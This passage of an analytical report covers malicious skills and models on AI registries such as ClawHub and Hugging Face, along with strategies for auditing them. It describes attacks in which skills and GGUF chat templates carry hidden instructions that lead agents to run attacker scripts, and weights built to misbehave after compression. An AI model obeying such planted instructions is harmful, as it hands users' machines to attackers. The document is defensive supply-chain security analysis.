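- VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports 1,184 packages from 12 accounts by 5 February, 677 of them from one account.
- Koi had raised its own total to 824 by 16 February, when the registry had more than 10,700 skills.
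- The security company Acronis counted 575 from 13 accounts, according to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*.

Growth alone cannot explain the differences, because Koi's total on 16 February was lower than the total VPNCentral gives for 5 February. The higher figure may include packages the registry had already removed, or several versions of the same skill. Snyk's confirmed total from about the same time was far lower, at 76.

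In all the counts, very few people were responsible. Two accounts had published 93% of the skills that Acronis identified. Koi's 341 skills fall into four groups by method: a main campaign of 335, and smaller groups of three, two and one. The 335 used nearly identical tactics, so anyone who recognized one could search for the rest. Koi's audit therefore amounts to about four separate discoveries. The three smaller groups are better evidence that the audit was thorough, because finding one of the 335 would not have led to them.

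The skills in the group of two gave the attacker control of the computer, but they also appeared to do their advertised job of searching a prediction market, so a satisfied user would have had no reason to complain. By contrast, the main campaign's instructions were in plain English, and a careful reader might have wondered why a tool for summarizing videos needed a separate program from a stranger. Thousands of people or agents seem to have downloaded these skills anyway.

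### How long the uploads stayed unnoticed

Several of the known delays are short. JFrog caught the AI agent's uploads on the day they appeared. Malspark took two to five days, depending on the repository, and Koi finished its audit six days after the first ClawHavoc uploads. Two of the five skills in Unit 42's study appeared on 17 May, so its researchers found them within two weeks. The fake Qwen2 campaign began in September, and Pluto Security was still counting downloads on 28 October, but the date it found the first repository isn't public.

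These discoveries didn't depend on popularity. The AI agent's models were hours old and had no known users when JFrog found them. A specialist can therefore reach a little-used artifact before any community has formed around it. In Raymond's many-eyes argument the order is reversed, with users arriving first and one of them noticing the fault.

However, a list of discovered cases makes discovery look faster than it is, because it leaves out uploads that nobody has found yet. Suppose malicious uploads arrive at a steady rate for six months. Half are easy to spot, and each of those is found after five days. Each of the others has the same chance of being found every day, and takes two years to find on average. After six months, about nine in ten known cases would be easy ones, so a reader of the incident reports would conclude that discovery usually takes less than a week, even though 46% of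 all the malicious uploads would still be online and unnoticed.

The share of malicious uploads that remains undiscovered is unknown. It could be tiny or large, because even Malspark's registry-wide scan tested for only a few signs of attack.

People who have a malicious upload may also not be warned as soon as someone finds it. HiddenLayer published its first report within hours, and *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) had covered Koi's results by 3 February. ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about the two models it had found on 20 January 2025 but waited 17 days to announce them publicly. The delay may have given Hugging Face time to improve its scanner before attackers read about the gap in it, but anyone who had already loaded one of the models may have heard nothing during those 17 days.

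### 28,412 downloads of a model that wasn't there

The most popular fake Qwen2 repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October but contained no model. The only thing to run was code that mined cryptocurrency on the user's server. Thousands of people should have noticed that the model was missing.

Suppose again that each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing and reporting a fault. If 28,412 people had tried this repository, the chance of no report would be less than one in a trillion. For a 50% chance of no report, the reporting rate would have to be about one in 41,000, or the number of real users only about 690. Unless someone reported the fault privately to Hugging Face, either users hardly ever report a broken model or very few of the downloads involved a person, or both. When a free model doesn't work, people often just try another one.

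Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main digital wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers also saw nine victim machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later. Antipov suggests that an administrator may have stepped in. If so, someone spotted the problem quickly, but an administrator's first concern is to clean up the company's own servers, and the discovery would have protected nobody else unless that person also told Hugging Face.

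Attackers can also raise download counts themselves. The fake OpenAI model gained 200,000 downloads in a day, a number HiddenLayer initially described as "likely artificially inflated". The summary in the updated version gives the same number without that warning, so someone who read only that version could easily mistake it for a count of victims. Attackers probably benefit from fake downloads because a place on the trending list makes an unknown account look trustworthy. Fake downloads also undermine the advice to prefer popular models.

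### Outsiders could look

Defenders of open release can reasonably answer skeptics that scrutiny by professionals counts as community scrutiny, since Raymond never required the person who finds a bug to be an amateur. None of the seven finders ran the registry involved, and in at least four cases they caught something that its automatic checks had missed. The scanners that Protect AI and JFrog supply to Hugging Face did not flag the most popular fake Qwen2 model. JFrog's own researchers later found the AI agent's second model, for which the site had shown no warning.

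Their work sometimes helped users of models that nobody had examined, as the reports to Protect AI's huntr program did. After ReversingLabs reported the two models, Hugging Face changed its pickle scanner to recognize similar files.

Outsiders can inspect much software that isn't open source, as long as they can download it. Koi, for example, had previously tracked similar attacks in browser extension stores, where many extensions are proprietary. Access to the files made these investigations possible, and open licenses weren't strictly necessary.

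"Open" can mean that anyone may inspect an artifact or that anyone may publish one. Attackers took advantage of ClawHub's lax publishing rules in early 2026, and Koi could catch them because the files were public. A registry could restrict publishing and still let everyone inspect what it hosts. The incidents are therefore good evidence for keeping files open to inspection, but they offer little support for letting strangers publish without checks.

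These seven cases don't show that closed systems are safer. Outsiders can't audit every private plug-in, so there is no comparable list of cases for closed systems. A vendor that finds a malicious plug-in may fix the problem without disclosing it. Open registries will therefore tend to have a longer public record of attacks, even if attacks are equally common in both.

### Takedowns and what came after

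Hugging Face acted quickly once security companies contacted it. It removed the two ReversingLabs models in less than 24 hours and disabled the AI agent's repositories on the day they appeared. Malspark's five were gone within two days of the scan. Hugging Face took much longer to deal with some deepfake models that broke its rules. It is easier to agree that something is malware, and a technical analysis from a well-known company probably gets more attention than a message from a stranger.

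ClawHub's record is weaker. VPNCentral reports that many ClawHavoc skills remained available after the first removals. JFrog publicly described another malicious skill, omnicogg, in March 2026, but people could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later, and its page still showed a clean VirusTotal result. The problem was already public, so the failure came at the fourth step, removal. ClawHub deleted the skill only after Unit 42 reported it along with the other four.

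Attackers can easily replace what a registry removes. A few days after Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first fake Qwen2 models, another 19 repositories appeared. On ClawHub, the two skills published on 17 May closely followed the pattern of the original campaign, which Koi had described in detail more than three months earlier. The automatic audit passed one of them and gave no verdict on the other. A server from the first wave was also still supplying malware to new skills.

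In December 2026 the same tactic appeared on a larger scale in Hugging Face Spaces, the site's hosted web apps. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) describes 3,501 Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories that advertised fake video game cheats. At least one of the installers they promoted contained a program that steals data from Windows computers. Scans of model repositories, such as Malspark's only days earlier, would not have included these pages.

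## Ways to extend coverage

Registries and the makers of AI software could extend coverage in seven main ways. Each helps with different steps, from looking at an artifact to telling its users about a fault.

| Strategy | Step it helps most | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Safe formats, safe loading and limited permissions | Limits harm even if nobody looks | Makers of libraries and agents |
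| Checking every upload and edit | Looking | Registries |
| Auditing by lineage | Looking | Registries and base-model developers |
| Signatures and records of origin | Telling users | Publishers and makers of conversion tools |
| Choosing audits by risk | Looking | Registries and outside researchers |
| AI-run audits | Looking and seeing the fault | Registries and security companies |
| Bounties and paid reviewers | Seeing and reporting the fault | Registries and security companies |

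### Making unexamined files less dangerous

If a file format can't hold code, nobody has to inspect those files for hidden code. Hugging Face created the Safetensors format for this purpose. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announces a group of companies that will share open security tools, Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the main library for building models.

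Even popular publishers have been slow to give up pickle, a format that can run code. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle files were downloaded more than 400 million times a month and included 29 of the 100 most-downloaded models and over 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

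For models that still use pickle, a restricted loader can block any function that isn't on an approved list. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and now uses it by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model this loader would reject. Some library makers switch the restriction off to keep such models working.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which uses each library's source code to make a separate list of the functions a harmless model would need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and added about 2.6% to the loading time. It also blocked about a fifth of the 252 harmless models, which would give some users a reason to turn it off too.

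Safe settings can also have flaws. Digregorio and colleagues found ways to run code despite the "safe mode" of Keras, another model library, even though the main part of a Keras file is plain data. They conclude that a file format cannot guarantee safe loading. But a loader is a much better subject for community scrutiny than an adapter with 30 downloads, because millions of people use the same few loaders. Once developers fix a loader, everyone who updates it is safer, even if they run obscure models.

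Agent makers can apply the same idea to skills and MCP servers by limiting what each one may do. Three of November's malicious GGUF repositories relied on an agent to download and run a script, which an agent without permission to run commands could not have done. The main drawback is inconvenience, since an agent that asks for approval too often will annoy its users, who may start approving everything.

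Limited permissions don't help when the harm needs no unusual access. The ClawHub skill that posed as a financial adviser only had to recommend its publisher's links. Safe formats don't change what a model has learned, and models with new designs will still need custom code.

### Checking every upload and every edit

Hugging Face already scans most uploads for malware, but not all registries do. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for user-contributed models on Kaggle, which relies mainly on isolating its cloud notebooks. PyTorch Hub fetches models from GitHub repositories instead of hosting them. Extending basic scans to registries like these may help more than adding another scanner to Hugging Face.

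Registries need to rescan files after upload, because publishers can change them. The account Mir2k added hidden instructions to its GGUF files days after uploading them. Registries also need to rescan old files whenever someone writes a new test. One pass over Hugging Face with ModelShield would take about 11,200 machine-hours, or about $11,000 at a dollar an hour, plus the cost of moving the files.

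Scanners that monitor what a model does can catch code that a search for known patterns would miss. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested one such scanner on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face. The scanner flagged 23 models, all of which the researchers confirmed by hand were malicious. That is about one in 3,400, close to the one in 2,600 that Ali and Case found with ModelShield. Nobody examined the unflagged models by hand, so the number of malicious models the scanner missed is unknown.

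Using several scanners catches more malicious files but also raises more false alarms. Suppose five scanners each wrongly flag 1% of harmless uploads, independently of each other. A registry that investigates every flag will check about 4.9% of harmless uploads, or about 120 a day at Hugging Face's rate of 2,500 new models a day. If it investigates only when at least two scanners agree, it will check only two or three harmless uploads a day, but it will miss malicious files that only one scanner can recognize. A sensible compromise would be to run a slower automatic check on any flagged upload, such as running the model in isolation, and have people review only the uploads that fail both checks.

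Scanning mostly helps find problems, though registries can act quickly on a clear result. After Ali and Case reported a model that gave an attacker remote access, Hugging Face removed it within two days, and Amazon took action against the server that controlled it. That doesn't help people who had already downloaded the model. Hugging Face sells detailed request records to some publishers, so it could presumably use the same data to warn signed-in users when it removes a file they have downloaded.

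### Auditing by lineage

Many artifacts are copies or close variants of others, so a registry could test each parent thoroughly and then examine only what its derivatives changed. Among the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted, for example, compressed copies outnumbered originals by more than two to one.

The chat template is an obvious part of a GGUF conversion to compare with the parent model's. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* checked the 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for templates that differed from common or inherited ones. A program can set aside every template that matches the parent's, leaving far fewer for a person to read. The same comparison could have flagged all five malicious repositories that Düzgün reported in November, since each had extra instructions in its template.

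Recognizing duplicates also saves work. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, found the same compressed copy of Microsoft's phi3.5 in Ollama's official library and three Hugging Face repositories. Two of the Hugging Face files were identical to Ollama's, so comparing hashes would reveal the duplicates. The third had a different hash, and only comparing the weights showed that they were the same.

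Patodiya's main experiment shows why a registry needs to test each combination of model and compression method, rather than test a conversion tool once and trust everything it produces. The experiment covered 305 official Ollama versions of models that can write code. Seven of them (2.3%) barely worked. Six solved none of 164 programming tasks, and the other solved six. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same weights each time, so the compression method had ruined them, not tampering. Yet the same method left a smaller model from the same family working.

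Patodiya's initial screen of 15 tasks takes about 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, one card could screen a file from each of Hugging Face's 226,310 GGUF repositories in about 11 weeks, not counting downloads. But the screen only checks whether a model can write working code, so an unsafe model could still pass. Ollama was still offering the five rebuilt files unchanged in October, two months after the test.

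Repairing a conversion tool doesn't repair the files it has already made, either. In 2024 the developers of llama.cpp, the program behind most GGUF files, fixed a bug that left out information a model needs to split text correctly. Two years later, 26 of the 305 Ollama versions still lacked that information.

Fine-tunes benefit least from audits of their parents, because training can change a model's behavior in ways that nobody can predict from the parent. Han and Takahashi's safety patch is a partial remedy, since people can add one patch to many fine-tunes in the same model family. On average, it recovered about 55% of what the Llama models had lost across safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability, and about 36% for the Qwen models. But users still have to install the patch and test the result. The researchers also warn that publishing such patches could help people who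 want to weaken safeguards.

Registries would also need much better records of lineage, since fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models name a parent.

### Signatures and records of origin

A digital signature lets a user confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways harmful code could reach someone who loads a model, and signing helps with them to different degrees. It exposes tampering on a mirror site or in transit. It may help if someone hijacks a trusted publisher's account, provided the signing key is stored elsewhere. It doesn't stop an attacker who copies a good model, adds harmful code and publishes the result under a new name, because the attacker can sign that version too.

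Signing also loses much of its value when someone converts the model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that developers sign the original weights, while people at home usually run a compressed copy that someone else made. The maker of the copy can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy is faithful to the original. To prove that, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

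Liu and Tsai measured how often outsiders have enough information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files, and looked for four things:

- the uncompressed weights;
- any calibration data used in the compression;
- the version of the compression program;
- the settings and type of computer used to build that program.

The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories. Only 19 gave the compression program's version, and none recorded how the program was built, so the score was 0 out of 198. These details matter because small differences in how a program rounds numbers can produce different compressed files from the same weights.

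Publishers could make their files reproducible with little effort. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen repositories. With only the information on the models' pages, they could reproduce one. After they added the exact compression type for each part of the model and turned off one rounding shortcut, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor. Turning off the shortcut had a negligible effect on quality. This can work on a large scale, since independent rebuilds of ordinary software now reproduce over 96% of the packages in Debian.

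This might be the most valuable of the seven strategies for little-used conversions. Outsiders made nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen's models. If anyone could confirm that a conversion was a faithful copy, its users would benefit from the scrutiny that Qwen's original weights receive.

The method misses some attacks, however. Liu and Tsai's rebuilds took the chat template from the publisher's own file, so they would have reproduced a malicious template without flagging it. Researchers have also shown that someone can prepare weights that misbehave only after compression, and a perfect rebuild would reproduce that fault.

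Written records of a model's components are also incomplete. An AI bill of materials is a standard list of what went into a model, such as its parent model and training data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated these lists automatically from Hugging Face repositories and scored them out of 100. The average was 54, and no list scored above 69. Coverage was lowest for information that publishers have to write themselves, averaging about 20%. Casper and colleagues list tracing models' origins and uses among the open technical problems for open models.

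Registries can also verify publishers' identities. Badges have not predicted which MCP servers are safe, but verification could still make it harder for attackers to return. The people behind the fake Qwen2 models returned within days of losing their accounts, and a few accounts published most of the ClawHavoc skills. An identity check that takes an honest hobbyist ten minutes would slow such campaigns considerably. It would also end anonymous publishing, which some people have good reasons to want. A registry could preserve some anonymous publishing by requiring checks only for accounts that publish many artifacts or ask users to run code.

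### What random audits can find

Suppose that a registry examined repositories chosen at random, and that its auditors always recognized a malicious one. If *k* of *N* repositories are malicious and the auditors examine *n*, the chance that they miss every malicious one is approximately

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

Malspark's scan found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by random sampling, the auditors would have to examine about 1.48 million repositories. This follows from (1 − *n*/*N*)^5 = 0.05, which gives *n*/*N* = 0.45, where *n* is the number examined and *N* is the total. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 135 years of full-time work and would find, on average, just over two of the five.

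Limiting the audit to the 226,310 GGUF repositories reduces the number to about 102,000, or nine years of work. That reduction depends on knowing in advance where the malicious files are.

Random audits are much better at measuring common faults. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen artifacts and find no case of a fault, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1% of all artifacts, because they would miss a fault with a 1% rate only about 5% of the time. At ten minutes each, the 300 audits would take 50 hours. They would have about a one in 2,200 chance of including any of Malspark's five. At the higher rate of one malicious file in 3,400, auditors would need to examine about 10,000 files for a 95% chance of finding one.

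Outsiders can run such a survey without the registry's help, because Hugging Face's public interface lists every public model. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used it to collect 2,669,509 repositories on 28 February 2026. A particularly useful survey would run the same safety test on 300 fine-tunes with fewer than 200 downloads and 300 popular ones. It would usually detect a difference as large as that between rates of 10% and 3%, and would test the many-eyes argument far more directly than counts of stars or reported flaws.

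### Choosing what to audit

To find rare malware, auditors have to look where it is more likely to be. If a rule selected 2% of new uploads and that 2% included 60% of the malicious ones, an hour spent on the selected uploads would find 30 times as many malicious files as an hour spent on random ones. At Hugging Face's rate, the rule would select 50 uploads a day, which one person could review in a little over eight hours.

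Such a rule might use signals seen in the public cases. At least three of the seven imitated a well-known model, the fake OpenAI model had a sudden jump in downloads, and the fake Llama model came from a new account.

None of these signs would work well alone. Most honest makers of derivative models also put the parent model's name in the title. Access to passwords or commands is a sensible warning sign for skills, but Nvidia's scanner, which checks the permissions a skill requests, flagged nearly half of ClawHub. Flagging only uploads that combine several signs, such as a new account, a famous name and a file that differs from the supposed parent, would produce a much shorter list.

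Reviewing files after a sudden rise in downloads mainly limits damage, because people have already downloaded the file by the time a registry notices the rise. It could still have led reviewers to the fake OpenAI model before the model reached the trending list. A registry could also keep a new account's uploads off that list until someone has examined the files, and honest publishers would lose only a few hours of publicity.

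Selecting uploads for audit by risk leaves some users exposed. An upload meant for one company may never have more than a few downloads, and attackers can learn what attracts attention and avoid it. Registries should therefore audit some uploads at random, partly to find out what their selection rules miss.

### AI auditors, bounties and paid reviewers

Language models can now read code and documentation cheaply enough to make obscure artifacts worth checking. At the rate Holzbauer and colleagues paid to compare each flagged skill with that skill's repository, checking all 238,180 skills they collected would cost about $2,000.

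AI auditors make many mistakes. Oliveira and Fiser confirmed only 4% of a sample of findings. One remedy is to make the auditor demonstrate each flaw. NVIDIA's announcement describes Microsoft's MDASH system, in which specialized AI agents search for bugs, debate them and then prove that they are exploitable. That should save reviewers a lot of time, but it won't help much with a skill that has misleading instructions and no bug.

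AI-run tests of models' behavior cost more than reading code, because someone has to run each model. Giving Han and Takahashi's 12,538 prompts to 2,500 new models a day would produce about 31 million answers to judge. A 300-prompt test would miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, but it would reduce the total to 750,000 answers, which a large registry could probably manage.

When flaws are found faster, repair also becomes the bottleneck. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it. Even so, a typical MCP server has about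 two contributors, who could easily ignore a long list of automated reports.

The shortage of maintainers matters most when a server or skill published in good faith has a serious flaw. If the author doesn't respond, the registry can show a warning or hide it from search results, but somebody else would have to write the fix. The shortage matters less for malicious uploads, because the registry can remove them without the publisher's help.

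Bounties pay people for faults they report. They work best when a discovery applies to many artifacts, as with the reports to Protect AI's huntr program. Paying for each faulty adapter would be riskier, since someone could publish bad adapters and then report them. A bounty also can't make anyone interested in a particular file, because researchers choose targets that pay well for their time, and those are usually popular.

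Registries could also hire reviewers. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,500 new models a day would take about 84 full-time people. At $100,000 each, they would cost $8.4 million a year, and clearing the existing backlog would cost about $30 million more. These sums are large but plausible for a major technology company. But ten minutes is barely enough to install a language model, so reviewers could read descriptions, templates and code but not properly test how models behave.

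### Who has to act

Small publishers have few legal duties to test what they upload. The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, and European Commission guidelines from July 2025 explain when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. Generally, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a full fine-tune, that means training on roughly a third as much text as the original developer, who often used trillions of words. A hobbyist might use ten million words, and compressing a model involves no training.

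The Act can still affect little-used models through the companies that use them. A company that builds an obscure fine-tune into a high-risk product, such as a system for screening job applicants, would have duties for that product. Those duties give the company a reason to test the model, but the model's other users may never see the results.

US state laws are aimed even more clearly at large companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. California already requires large developers to publish frameworks. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, again only for large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Demanding such audits from a student who uploads an adapter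 would be unreasonable. With these laws limited to large developers, most little-used models and tools depend on checks that registries choose to provide.

Registries also decide what to do with the results. Audnai, which published the model for cyberattacks that Hugging Face removed in October, says another of its models refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, according to Stokel-Walker. Audnai had run a safety test and used the result as advertising. More testing won't change what happens to such models until Hugging Face makes clear which ones it will remove.

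Security companies now supply most of Hugging Face's third-party scans, and they gain publicity and threat data in return. In its announcement, NVIDIA calls on companies and governments to invest in shared tools for testing AI systems. Its alliance includes Hugging Face, GitHub, OpenClaw, JFrog and Snyk, so many of the organizations that could coordinate checks already belong. The announcement sets no target for how many artifacts its members will examine.

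Hugging Face may soon have a much richer owner. In September 2026, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a key distribution point for AI and could use it to hurt rivals. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to finish the purchase in the first half of 2027.

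Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder, and says Nvidia can help improve its safety and model evaluation. He doesn't say how much Nvidia will spend on this or whether little-used models will benefit. A ten-minute review of every new model would cost $8.4 million, less than a tenth of a percent of the purchase price.

Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest. Huang calls it the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, so it would be judging its own models alongside its competitors'. Warning labels can put users off a model, so a mistaken one could lose a rival many downloads. Hugging Face could reduce this risk by continuing to show results from several outside scanners and by publishing its rules for warnings and removals.
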